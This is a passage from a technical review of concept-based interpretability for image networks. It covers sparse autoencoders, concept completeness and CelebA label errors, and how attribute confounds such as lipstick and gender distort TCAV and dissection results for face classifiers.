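and they differ only in what they allow *U* and *V* to contain. In *k*-means, every code has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In PCA, the concepts must be at right angles. In NMF, nothing may be negative. In an SAE, a trained encoder has to produce the codes, and each code may have only a few non-zero entries.

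This common frame makes the methods comparable. Fel and colleagues applied three of them to the last layer of several networks, using 10 ImageNet classes. To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the pictures, paired up the most similar ones and calculated how far apart they were. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in the codes | Instability |
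|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

PCA rebuilds the activations best, but every picture uses every concept, and a new sample of pictures produces quite different concepts. Clustering rebuilds the activations worst, but each picture uses few concepts, and those concepts change little with a new sample. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise between the two.

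The paper also uses existing methods to measure each concept's importance. A good reconstruction shows only that a concept is present in the activations. Grass, for instance, may be needed to rebuild the activations for photographs of St Bernards without helping the network to recognise the dog. We can measure how much a concept contributes to recognition by applying pixel attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, to the codes instead of the pixels. If the last step before the logit is a weighted sum, the logit splits exactly into one contribution per concept, like the 4 and 3 for Picture 3. The paper proves that, in this case, several of these methods rank the concepts in the best possible order for tests that remove or add them one at a time.

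Because this works for individual pictures, it can explain individual mistakes. For a network's "lemon" class, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. The same concept led the network to label an orange as a lemon. When "a pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important concept, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Completeness

A list of concepts may leave out something the network depends on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed a measure of this, called completeness, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It asks how much of the network's accuracy survives if the later layers receive only the information in the concepts:

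completeness = (accuracy with concepts only − accuracy of guessing) / (normal accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a "smiling" classifier is normally 90% accurate, guessing is 50% accurate, and predicting from a set of concepts alone is 80% accurate. The completeness of those concepts is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75, so a quarter of the classifier's accuracy above guessing depends on information the concepts don't capture.

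The same work introduced ConceptSHAP, which divides this total among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose "raised mouth corners" alone has a completeness of 0.50, "visible teeth" alone has 0.30, and both together have 0.75. Mouth corners add 0.50 if we count them first and 0.45 if we count them second, so their share is the average, 0.475. The same calculation gives teeth a share of 0.275, and the two shares add up to 0.75.

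ICE's measure is similar but counts how often the network gives the same answer from the rebuilt activations as from the original ones. This is stricter in one way, because a network and its reconstruction could both be 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different pictures. Completeness would then be 1, although the two agreed on as few as 80% of the pictures.

Concepts with high completeness can still be hard for people to understand. In the ICE experiments, PCA preserved the network's answers best but produced the concepts that people recognised least often. In the extreme case, a single direction can be complete and explain very little. If a "smiling" classifier ends in a weighted sum, the direction of its weight vector captures everything needed to compute the logit. Treated as a concept, that direction has a completeness of 1, but the resulting explanation is only that the network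 labels people as smiling when it computes a high "smiling" score.

### Different runs, different concepts

Several sets of concepts can often rebuild the same activations equally well. If a layer produces only the rows (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 3), the concepts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) rebuild them exactly, but so do the two rows themselves when used as concepts. A rule that rewards sparse codes would favour the second solution, since each picture then needs only one concept. Fewer sets of concepts would fit if the data also included a picture with just one of the original concepts, as in the first example.

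SAEs have this problem on a large scale. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data with different random starting points. They compared both the dictionaries and the codes, because a stable dictionary does not ensure stable codes. For example, a dictionary might contain the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One encoder could describe the activations (1, 1) as the sum of the first two vectors, and another as the third vector alone. If the vectors stood for "open mouth", "visible teeth" and "laughing", the two explanations would differ even though both were accurate.

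The researchers made three successive changes to the standard TopK design. First, they allowed negative latents, so that one vector can represent both a feature and its opposite. Then they added a penalty that pushes vectors that are likely to be active together towards right angles with each other. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with a more powerful one that refines the code over several steps. The table gives results for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, with 768 activations, 4,096 dictionary vectors and *K* = 40. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

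| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative latents | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With the new encoder as well | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

If each run activates 40 latents for an input, an overlap of 0.519 means that about 27 match. The penalty raises this number to about 29 or 30, while the new encoder lowers it to 21. No single version has both lower error and better stability on these images, although Nelson and colleagues describe their designs as having both. On artificial data built from a known dictionary, the full design was almost perfectly stable, with an overlap of up to 0.997. The remaining instability on real activations may come from the training process, as Nelson and colleagues suggest, or from activations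 that aren't sums of a few fixed vectors.

A concept from a single SAE run may be an accident of that run. Training several SAEs and keeping only the concepts that recur would guard against this, though a recurring concept can still be a mixture.

### Naming the concepts

A discovered concept consists of a direction and a set of pictures, and its name is someone's guess about what the pictures share. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Those answers are compatible, but they would lead to different predictions about whether a picture of someone's legs fits the concept.

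People also don't notice when they have misunderstood a concept. In the two ImageNet settings of the ICE experiment, participants who saw PCA's concepts were right much less often than those who saw NMF's but were about as confident.

Researchers can't inspect thousands of latents themselves, so they often use a language model to describe them. The model compares examples that strongly activate a latent with examples that don't, and proposes a description. A model then applies the description to new examples, and the researchers check whether its predictions match the latent's values. This check catches descriptions that are plainly wrong, but it can't distinguish between concepts that nearly always appear together, as glasses and old age may in a collection of faces.

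Even a correct name may cover only part of a concept. Klotz and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens:

- **Splitting:** one concept spreads over several latents, such as one for thick frames and one for thin frames.
- **Absorption:** a general latent for glasses stays silent on sunglasses because a specialised latent has taken them over.
- **Composition:** concepts that often appear together, such as beards and short hair, share a latent.

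To measure how well latents correspond to human concepts, the method compares them with existing labels and allows several latents to stand for one concept. Suppose six of ten pictures show glasses. One latent is active for four of those six and no others. A second is active for the other two and for one picture without glasses. The *F*₁ score, which balances missed pictures against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, is 0.80 for the first latent alone. Counting glasses as present when either latent is active raises it to 0.92. The method keeps adding the latent that best covers the pictures still missed, and stops when the score no longer improves.

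A latent could still match an attribute by coincidence in one set of images, so they also built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. Latents matched to "striped belly" should switch on in the second image, and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off. This tests whether a latent responds to the attribute itself, provided the image generator changed nothing else.

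On two general-purpose image networks, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the edits, so Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Of the scores they tested, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones with random weights. An SAE that has learned nothing may therefore score well on some published measures of interpretability. However, a latent gets no credit in label-based scores for a meaningful pattern that nobody has labelled, and finding such patterns is a main reason to use an SAE.

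### Concepts with several dimensions

All of these methods assume that a concept is one direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. This suits "eyeglasses" but not the angle of lighting. Light can fall on a face from any angle, and a network might represent the angles as points on a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. An SAE would have to split the circle into separate latents for light from the left, from above and so on. A user looking at these latents would see several seemingly unrelated concepts and might never notice that they form a circle.

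*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAEs that group dictionary vectors into blocks. The sparsity rule in the basic version keeps the few blocks with the longest codes and lets the numbers inside a block vary freely. If a block of two vectors has the code (3, 4), its length of 5 measures how strongly the concept is present, and the proportions of 3 and 4 give the picture's position on the circle.

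The first test of the block method used artificial activations made by adding up points from circles, spheres and similar shapes. Three versions of the method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This test favours the block method because the data were generated according to the method's own assumption.

The results on real networks are therefore more informative. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did. The concepts typically had two to four dimensions, and some represented lighting and shadows. In an older image classifier, units that researchers had known as separate curve detectors turned out to read from one continuous shape covering all orientations. If facial properties such as head angle behave similarly, a list of SAE latents could make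 a network's concepts look more numerous and more separate than they are.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have also done poorly in some direct comparisons, most of them on language models. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In each setting studied, a classifier trained on an SAE's latents did not beat one trained directly on the language model's activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE did. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

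Peng and colleagues argue that these tasks all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, which puts an SAE at a disadvantage because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified, and cite work that used them to find which properties of a news headline predict how many people click on it. A standard probe can't do this, because someone has to choose a concept before training it.

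This distinction explains the mixed record fairly well, and it is a sensible guide for studying face networks. A researcher who already suspects that a gender classifier uses lipstick should test for it directly, while one who doesn't know what the classifier uses can train an SAE and look through the latents. The SAE's success is harder to verify, though, because there is no list of right answers to compare with the findings.

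Some methods try both to test named concepts and to discover new ones. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reserve part of the code for concepts the user names in advance and leave the rest free to capture whatever remains. They tried this on a CelebA gender classifier, among other networks. Someone still has to look at the pictures and guess what each free latent represents. If one seems to respond to raised cheeks, a researcher can then test that guess like any other concept.

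## Why are facial attributes hard to turn into concepts?

To build a concept set for "striped", a researcher can collect pictures of zebras, shirts, awnings and deckchairs. These pictures have little in common except the stripes, so a classifier that separates them from other pictures has to rely on the stripes. Lipstick, however, appears only on faces, always in the same place, and mostly on women who are wearing other makeup too. The pictures in a "lipstick" set therefore share many other properties, and a classifier could rely on those instead of the lipstick. Researchers often take such pictures from CelebA, whose labels have other problems.

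### Errors in CelebA's labels

CelebA has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people. Its creators wrote that a professional labelling company supplied the labels, but did not describe how. Wu, Bezold and colleagues checked these labels in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022). Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the pictures, which showed how far people can agree on each attribute. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of pictures that show the same photograph, for example at different brightness, and counted how often CelebA's labels for the two copies differed. They then estimated how many of CelebA's labels were wrong for the 12 attributes on which the two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time.

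| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Copies had different labels (of 5,068) | Wrong when the label is "yes" | Wrong when the label is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 49 | 316 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
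| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 | not estimated | not estimated |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | not estimated | not estimated |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | not estimated | not estimated |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | not estimated | not estimated |

The label error rate varies widely by attribute. At these rates, 100 pictures labeled "goatee" would include about 57 without one, while 100 labeled "eyeglasses" would include about 3 without glasses. A researcher can fix this by checking the pictures, which takes a few minutes for a set of 100.

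"High cheekbones" is more puzzling. Two people labelling it from scratch agreed no more often than chance, yet CelebA's labels for two copies of the same face usually match. CelebA's labellers may have followed some rule of their own. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.683 between "high cheekbones" and "smiling", so the rule may have depended largely on whether a smile had raised the cheeks. A "high cheekbones" concept set drawn from CelebA could then consist largely of smiling faces.

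Estimates of CelebA's overall error rate depend on whether they count pictures or individual labels. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the pictures have one or more wrong labels. Each picture has 40 labels, so an error rate of 1% per label would produce that figure if errors were independent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). A manual check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) found that 85% of CelebA's labels were correct. According to Wu and colleagues, that check used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" pictures for each attribute, so it gave the "yes" labels for rare attributes such as baldness, which are often wrong, more weight than they have in the collection.

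### Judgements, cut-offs and categories

Some attributes have no correct label. "Attractive" records what annotators thought, and Park and He show how strongly that depended on other traits. They grouped CelebA's other labels into bundles of traits that tend to occur together and assigned each picture to the bundle it matched best. In the bundle with youth, makeup and smiling, 75% of women and 28% of men were labelled "attractive". In the bundle with facial hair, grey hair, a double chin and a necktie, the figures were 6% and 10%. An "attractive" concept set from CelebA would therefore contain many young women in makeup, and a high TCAV score could reflect youth, gender or makeup.

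Other attributes, such as age and expression, vary continuously, but datasets divide them into categories, as Pal, Wang and Chellappa (2026) note in *DiffInf*. CelebA's label "young" requires a cut-off, so two people of nearly the same age can fall on opposite sides of it.

When a label has an unclear cut-off, as "mouth slightly open" does, networks can learn the annotators' errors. From the error rates in the table, a network that recognised open mouths perfectly would agree with CelebA's labels about 88% of the time. Wu and colleagues trained four networks on the original labels, and all of them agreed with the original test labels about 94% of the time. The networks had learned to reproduce many of the errors, which is possible only if the errors follow a pattern. The original annotators may have required a wider gap between the lips. When the researchers tested the same networks on corrected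 labels, accuracy fell to about 85%, while networks trained and tested on corrected labels reached about 95%. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) also found that training on the corrected labels gave a 10.18% better *F*₁ score than training on the original ones.

A researcher can avoid setting an age cut-off for a concept set by using only clear cases, such as people in their twenties and people over 65. But the resulting direction may not describe the difference between a 40-year-old's face and a 50-year-old's, because skin, hair and face shape do not all change at the same ages.

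Gender and race raise a different problem, because people dispute what the categories mean. "Male" is one of CelebA's most consistent labels, but that does not show what the label measures. Park and He treat it as a record of how someone else classified a person's appearance, which may differ from the person's sex or gender identity. The label has no category for non-binary people. A CAV built from this label represents the visible signs that annotators associated with men, including hairstyle and the absence of makeup.

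CelebA has no label for race. Its "pale skin" label is a poor substitute because, as Park and He point out, nobody has validated it as a measure of skin tone. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, think the label partly reflects how brightly lit a fair-skinned person was. Other collections do have racial categories. Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2022), in *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, use White, Black, Asian and Indian as mutually exclusive concepts, but acknowledge that ethnicity is not so clear-cut and that many people have mixed backgrounds. A direction that separates two of these groups may also pick up differences in hairstyle, lighting or the source of the photographs.

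### The lipstick confound

Even with perfect labels, a "lipstick" set would be hard to build. Suppose a researcher collects 100 pictures of people wearing lipstick, 95 of them women, and compares them with 100 random faces, 50 of them women. A rule that labels every woman "lipstick", regardless of her mouth, would correctly classify 95 pictures in the first set and the 50 men in the second, for an accuracy of 72.5%. It would have the same accuracy on new pictures with the same mix of people, so the usual test on held-out pictures would not expose it.

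If 95 of the counterexamples are also women, the gender rule correctly classifies 95 pictures in the first set but only 5 in the second. Its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, so the classifier has to use something other than gender.

Random faces are also a poor choice here because about half of them might show the concept they are meant to lack. In the duplicate pictures that Wu and colleagues examined, 48% had the label "wearing lipstick". Using only faces without lipstick would fix this but strengthen the confound. If just 20 of those 100 faces belong to women, the gender rule is right for 95 + 80 = 175 of the 200 faces, or 87.5%.

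A researcher who then applies this CAV to a gender classifier could get a high score for "lipstick" even if the classifier ignores lipstick, because the CAV would mostly represent gender.

Matching the number of women also leaves other makeup uncontrolled. Suppose 85 of 100 lipstick pictures show heavy makeup, compared with 35 of 100 counterexamples. A rule based on heavy makeup alone would classify 85 + 65 = 150 of the 200 pictures correctly, or 75%. This worry is realistic because Park and He found that lipstick in CelebA has a correlation of 0.802 with heavy makeup and −0.789 with "male".

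Networks trained on CelebA's attribute labels seem to learn the connection between lipstick and gender. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict these attributes and compared their Grad-CAM maps for different attributes, using a score that is 1 when two maps are identical. The maps for "wearing lipstick" and "male" scored 0.94, the highest of any attribute paired with "male". The lipstick maps covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, which suggests that the networks used signs of gender as evidence of lipstick.

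### Shared regions, crops and familiar people

Teotia and colleagues note that a smile, lipstick and stretched lips all appear at the mouth. If a layer divides a picture 224 pixels wide into a 7 by 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so a few cells carry the information about all three. A map of a CAV's length at each position therefore cannot distinguish them.

Shared regions can also make unrelated attributes look related. In the experiment by Serianni and colleagues, the maps for "eyeglasses" and "male" scored 0.86, although the correlation between the two predictions was only 0.26. The researchers then trained new networks to predict "male" using only pictures of people with glasses. These networks focused mainly on the mouth, presumably because the glasses hid the features they would otherwise have used. The original maps were similar because glasses and signs of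 gender were in the same part of the face.

Preparing the pictures can also remove the attribute being labelled. Alignment software rotates and scales each face so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions, then crops the picture, which can remove hair, hats, ears and necks. Wu and colleagues judged CelebA's labels from such crops, which probably explains many of the errors for necklaces, since the original annotators may have seen necklaces that the crop cut off. A "necklace" CAV trained on these crops has to rely largely on whatever else distinguishes people who wear necklaces. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a third label, "information not visible", which they needed for 797 pictures when they corrected the mouth labels. For a concept set, the simplest precaution is to inspect the pictures exactly as the network receives them.

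Concept sets can also leak identity. CelebA has about 20 pictures per person, so a careless search for glasses might return 100 pictures of 10 people, along with 100 counterexamples of 10 others. Because a face recognition network clusters pictures by person, the 200 templates behave almost like 20 points, which a linear classifier can easily split into two groups. The classifier could separate the two sets perfectly without any information about glasses, and the "glasses" direction would point towards those 10 people.

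People's habits make accessories harder to separate from identity. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that people have favourite accessories and that face recognition networks learn to use them as clues to identity, but they did not test this by changing the accessories.

Using one picture per person largely prevents the leak, and testing on people who weren't in the training set can reveal it, as with any probe. If accuracy is 98% on new pictures of the same people but 60% on new people, the classifier has mostly learned to recognize the people it was trained on. Duplicates must also be removed, because the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. CelebA's identity labels help with this but contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues mention a cleaned version that keeps 197,477 pictures of 9,996 people, and they still found a few errors in it.

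### Matched people and balanced sets

The most direct remedy is to photograph or find the same people with and without the attribute. Subtracting one picture's activations from the other's then cancels most of what belongs to the person, such as face shape. This works for glasses, hats and smiles. But nobody can provide pictures of one person with and without a naturally pointy nose, and pictures from before and after someone's hair turned grey also differ by years of ageing. Found pictures of a celebrity with and without lipstick can also differ in hairstyle and lighting, because celebrities may wear lipstick at premieres, with styled hair and flash photography, but not in the street. The method also leaves out everyone who always or never wears lipstick.

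Researchers can balance counterexamples by choosing them so that the examples and counterexamples have the same share of women, older people, people with heavy makeup and so on. This doesn't require matching pictures of the same person, but suitable pictures run out. Matching four yes-or-no properties creates 16 combinations, and CelebA has few pictures for some of them, such as men who wear lipstick but no other makeup. Serianni and colleagues cite earlier work that found an extreme gender imbalance in 13 of CelebA's 40 attributes.

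Using equal numbers of pictures with and without an attribute stops a classifier from succeeding by always giving the more common answer, but it can leave other traits unbalanced. Diniz and Schwartz balanced their pictures this way and concluded that this removed bias from their first analysis, though the lipstick pictures would still show mostly women.

Balancing also works only for properties that somebody has labelled. Serianni and colleagues trained networks on versions of CelebA after weakening the correlation between hair attributes and "male" from −0.5 to −0.1. The maps for wavy hair grew less similar to those for "male". The maps for blond hair did not change significantly, so the researchers suspected that an unlabelled property was connected to both blond hair and "male". They balanced the networks' training data, but an unlabelled property could affect a concept set in the same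 way.

### Synthetic faces and automatic labels

An image generator can in principle produce two faces that differ in one attribute. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020), a paper on reducing gender bias in attribute classifiers, shows how to find which changes to a generator's input control an attribute. It uses a generator trained on CelebA that turns 512 numbers into a face. The researchers generated 10,000 faces, labelled them with existing attribute classifiers, and trained linear classifiers to find one direction for an attribute and another for gender in the generator's input space.

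Like a CAV, these directions can mix attributes that tend to occur together. If the generator's training pictures show lipstick mostly on women, its lipstick direction may also make a face look more feminine. The labels come from classifiers, so the classifiers' errors carry over to the directions. A researcher should also use generated pictures in both sets being compared, because a classifier might otherwise separate the sets by traces of the generator.

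Pal and colleagues use a generator to repair attribute datasets. When a picture does not seem to match its label, they edit the picture to fit the label, while trying to preserve the person's identity. They report that this improves attribute classifiers. Editing pictures this way is risky for concept sets, because a picture edited to fit "attractive" would reflect the annotators' taste even more closely than the original.

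Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can produce new labels cheaply. Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, asked one such model, LLaVA-NeXT, a yes-or-no question about each of CelebA's 40 attributes for 1,000 pictures. Its answers matched the original labels 79.5% of the time. Agreement was 97.0% for eyeglasses, 59.1% for "attractive" and 22.6% for "pale skin". Where the model and the original label differed, two human reviewers labelled the attribute again. They agreed more often with the model on 20 attributes and with the original labels on the other 20. Lu and Zhong estimate the cost at about $4 for all 40,000 labels, compared with $530 to $2,420 at labelling services' published prices.

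A model can agree closely with attribute labels without detecting the attribute itself. Agreement for lipstick was 90.6%, but given the correlation that Park and He measured, answering "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man would match CelebA's lipstick labels about 89% of the time. The model may well have used the lips, but its score is little evidence that it did. Newer models are probably more accurate, and it would be sensible to compare them with the same gender rule.

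### Separating the directions afterwards

If better pictures are not available, a researcher can try to separate correlated directions after computing them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from pattern CAVs for all 40 CelebA attributes and adjust them together to minimise

loss = CAV loss + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

The CAV loss measures how well each direction fits its own concept. *C* is a matrix with one CAV per row, so *CC*ᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair when the CAVs have length 1. *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two CAVs with a similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty, because the pair appears twice in the matrix, and two CAVs at right angles add nothing. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

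The researchers tested this on two networks trained to recognise blond hair. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the CAVs were almost exactly at right angles to each other. To check whether the CAVs still represented their concepts, the researchers used the AUROC, which is the probability that a picture with the concept lies further along the CAV than a picture without it. The average AUROC fell only slightly, but the change varied by concept. In one network, it fell most for "young", rose most for "pale skin" and stayed about the same for "black hair". The score for "young" may have fallen because much of the evidence for youth lies in other labelled attributes, such as grey hair. Very large values of α made the average AUROC collapse.

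The benefit was clearest when the researchers added the "necktie" direction to a face inside an image generator. In their examples, the original CAV added a moustache and eyeglasses along with the necktie, while the adjusted CAV added the necktie with much less effect on the rest of the face.

They also ran a controlled test, putting a timestamp on 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others. A white box often appeared with the timestamp, so the two concepts became entangled. Removing the timestamp direction with the original CAV made the network slightly better on pictures with timestamps but much worse on clean ones. With the adjusted CAV, the network performed well on both.

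However, concept directions should not always be at right angles. Suppose a network has one activation for eye makeup and another for lip colour. Lipstick is then (0, 1) and heavy makeup, which includes both, is (1, 1). Their cosine similarity of 0.71 is accurate, because lipstick is part of heavy makeup. Forcing them to be at right angles might change the direction labelled "heavy makeup" to (1, 0), which represents only eye makeup. CelebA's labels also include "goatee" and "no beard", whose directions should point away from each other.

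The AUROC can't be used to tell whether an adjusted direction is better, because it is measured on pictures with the same correlations. A "lipstick" direction that partly represents gender gets a good AUROC on CelebA because most people wearing lipstick there are women. A stricter test would use pictures that break the correlation, such as men wearing lipstick and women in otherwise full makeup but no lipstick.

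## What do concept tests find in networks that classify age, gender or expression?

Researchers have applied concept tests to attribute classifiers in two ways. Some researchers search the network for units or directions that match a facial concept, which shows what the network encodes. Others alter a property of the image and measure how the output changes, which comes closer to showing what the network uses.

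### Matching single units with facial concepts

Network Dissection, the 2017 method for matching units with labelled concepts, compares the area of a picture where a unit is most active with a mask that marks the concept. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active over 40 squares of a grid, the mask covers 60 and they share 30, the IoU is 30/70, or about 0.43. The method names the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, unless that IoU is below 0.04.

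Network Dissection works poorly on faces because smiles and lipstick have nearly the same mask, and nobody can draw a mask for age or gender. Teotia and colleagues designed Hierarchical Network Dissection to deal with both problems.

They first assembled a Face Dictionary from three public image collections, including CelebA. Its 12 global concepts are categories of apparent age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone, illustrated by 11,000 pictures in all. Another 24,632 pictures illustrate 38 local concepts, which include parts of the face, attributes such as "rosy cheeks", and action units, the standard codes for movements of the facial muscles. AU-12, for example, is the code for pulling up the corners of the lips. Software made the masks by locating landmarks on each face and estimating an ellipse for each concept, so a "lipstick" mask marks where lipstick would normally be, not its actual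 outline.

For global concepts, the method ignores location and compares how strongly a unit responds to each group. Suppose a unit's highest activations are 0.9 and 0.6 for two pictures of men, and 0.5 and 0.2 for two pictures of women. The method ranks the four pictures from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest), multiplies each activation by its rank and averages the results for each group:

men: (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 2 = 2.7

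women: (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.6

The men's share of the total is 2.7/3.3, or 0.82. Teotia and colleagues call these shares probabilities, but they measure relative preference. A unit counts as biased towards a group if that group's share exceeds 0.55 for a concept with two groups or 0.30 for a concept with four. Both thresholds are only 0.05 above an equal split, because the shares are rarely far from equal. Without the same figures for an untrained network, it is hard to say how many units would exceed the thresholds by chance.

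For local concepts, the method first uses IoU to find the region of the face a unit responds to. It then computes a similar score for every concept in that region, multiplies it by the concept's IoU, and accepts each concept whose share is more than 1.5 times an equal share. A unit can therefore match several concepts. One unit in a gender classifier had its highest IoU, 0.19, with "5 o'clock shadow", so ordinary Network Dissection gave it that name. "Rosy cheeks" had an IoU of only 0.11 but a larger share (0.23, compared with 0.19 for "5 o'clock shadow"). The unit may respond to cheek texture, which would explain why it matches both.

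### What the units matched

Teotia and colleagues dissected two face recognition networks and four networks that estimated age, gender, attractiveness and smiling. The age network was wrong by 6.6 years on average, and the gender and smile networks were each about 91% accurate. In most of the six networks, roughly 70–80% of the units in the later layers matched at least one concept.

Unsurprisingly, most units in the age network preferred a particular age group, and the gender network had a balanced mix of units that preferred men and units that preferred women. Only the network that predicted attractiveness ratings had many units matched to action units. Teotia and colleagues connect this to earlier research on the role of expression in attractiveness.

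The results for the smile network were stranger, because most of its units responded more strongly to one gender. Many also matched "no beard" and "rosy cheeks", which are more common in pictures of women. The researchers found that 60% of the smiling faces in the training data were women, and concluded that the network had picked up this imbalance and used it to learn faster. The 60% figure alone doesn't establish that, because gender wouldn't help the network recognise a smile if women also made up 60% of the faces that weren't smiling. The matches also show only that the units encode gendered features, not that the "smiling" logit depends on them.

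A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what dissection can detect. The researchers trained gender classifiers on six versions of a dataset. In the first, half of the men and half of the women wore glasses. Over the other five, the share rose for men and fell for women until every man wore glasses and no woman did. The fully biased network had more than three times as many "eyeglasses" units as the balanced one, but all the networks in between had about as many as the balanced one. Someone who only counted "eyeglasses" units would have missed every bias except the most extreme. The number of units matched to the eye region was more informative, because it grew as the bias increased.

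In a second experiment, a growing share of the men's pictures were made greyscale and a growing share of the women's were made colour. The number of units that preferred greyscale or colour rose in all four layers examined, though in most layers it fluctuated along the way. Dissection seems to detect a property that affects the whole picture more readily than one confined to a small area.

### TCAV on gender and expression

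Few studies seem to have applied TCAV directly to classifiers of age, gender or expression, and some of those did so mainly to test the method. Aslam and colleagues tested a CelebA gender classifier for baldness, moustaches, lipstick and neckties to compare TCAV scores between layers. The 2022 review *Concept Embedding Analysis* lists a 2020 study in which Lucieri and colleagues used another CelebA gender classifier to evaluate a method for locating concepts. The Visual-TCAV result on lipstick and beards is another of these few applications.

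*Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) applied TCAV to networks that recognise emotion from several sources, including facial expressions and transcripts of speech. The concept set for faces contrasted extreme expressions with neutral, resting ones. This concept is very close to what the networks predict, since anger and excitement are extreme expressions. A high score would confirm that a network responds to expression, but would not show which part of the expression matters.

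Action units could make such tests more specific. AU-12 raises the corners of the lips and AU-15 lowers them, so they suggest opposite emotions while involving the same part of the face. A TCAV test with a concept set for each could tell them apart. Older evidence suggests that expression networks learn something similar to action units. *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?* (2015) trained a network on two expression datasets and visualised the patterns that most strongly activated its units. The patterns resembled action units, though this was a judgement by eye.

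In 2025, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues used action units to explain an expression classifier's output to users in words and pictures, and studied how this affected users' understanding and trust. Such an explanation can describe the face correctly but be wrong about the classifier. For example, a person's lip corners may be raised, but the classifier may be responding to the eyes. Testing this requires changing the lips without changing the eyes.

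### Moving a face along an attribute direction

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, made such changes with an image generator. They trained a smile classifier on CelebA, reaching 89.3% accuracy, and a generator that turns a code of 128 numbers into a face. For each attribute, they computed a direction as for a CAV, but in the generator's input space, using the codes of 800 pictures with the attribute and 800 without it. They balanced the pictures for smiling so that the direction would not simply add a smile.

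If *f* is the smile classifier's output, *G* the generator, *z* a code and *d* an attribute direction, then

score sensitivity = average of [*f*(*G*(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*z*))]

Suppose adding makeup raises the probability of "smiling" from 0.45 to 0.55 for one generated face and from 0.80 to 0.90 for another. The score sensitivity is 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first face's label changes from "not smiling" to "smiling", so Denton and colleagues also count how often the label flips in each direction.

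Changes to youth, blond hair, stubble or makeup flipped some of the classifier's smile predictions, although these attributes should be irrelevant to a smile and the mouth looked nearly the same to the researchers. The classifier's scores changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved along a direction, and changed most for faces that already scored near the decision threshold.

Denton and colleagues chose not to manipulate CelebA's "male" attribute. They argued that doing so would only change a set of features that people associate with gender, and that presenting this as a change of gender would reinforce stereotypes. They recommend manipulating observable features such as facial hair instead.

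### Causal effects compared with TCAV scores

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect they want to measure as

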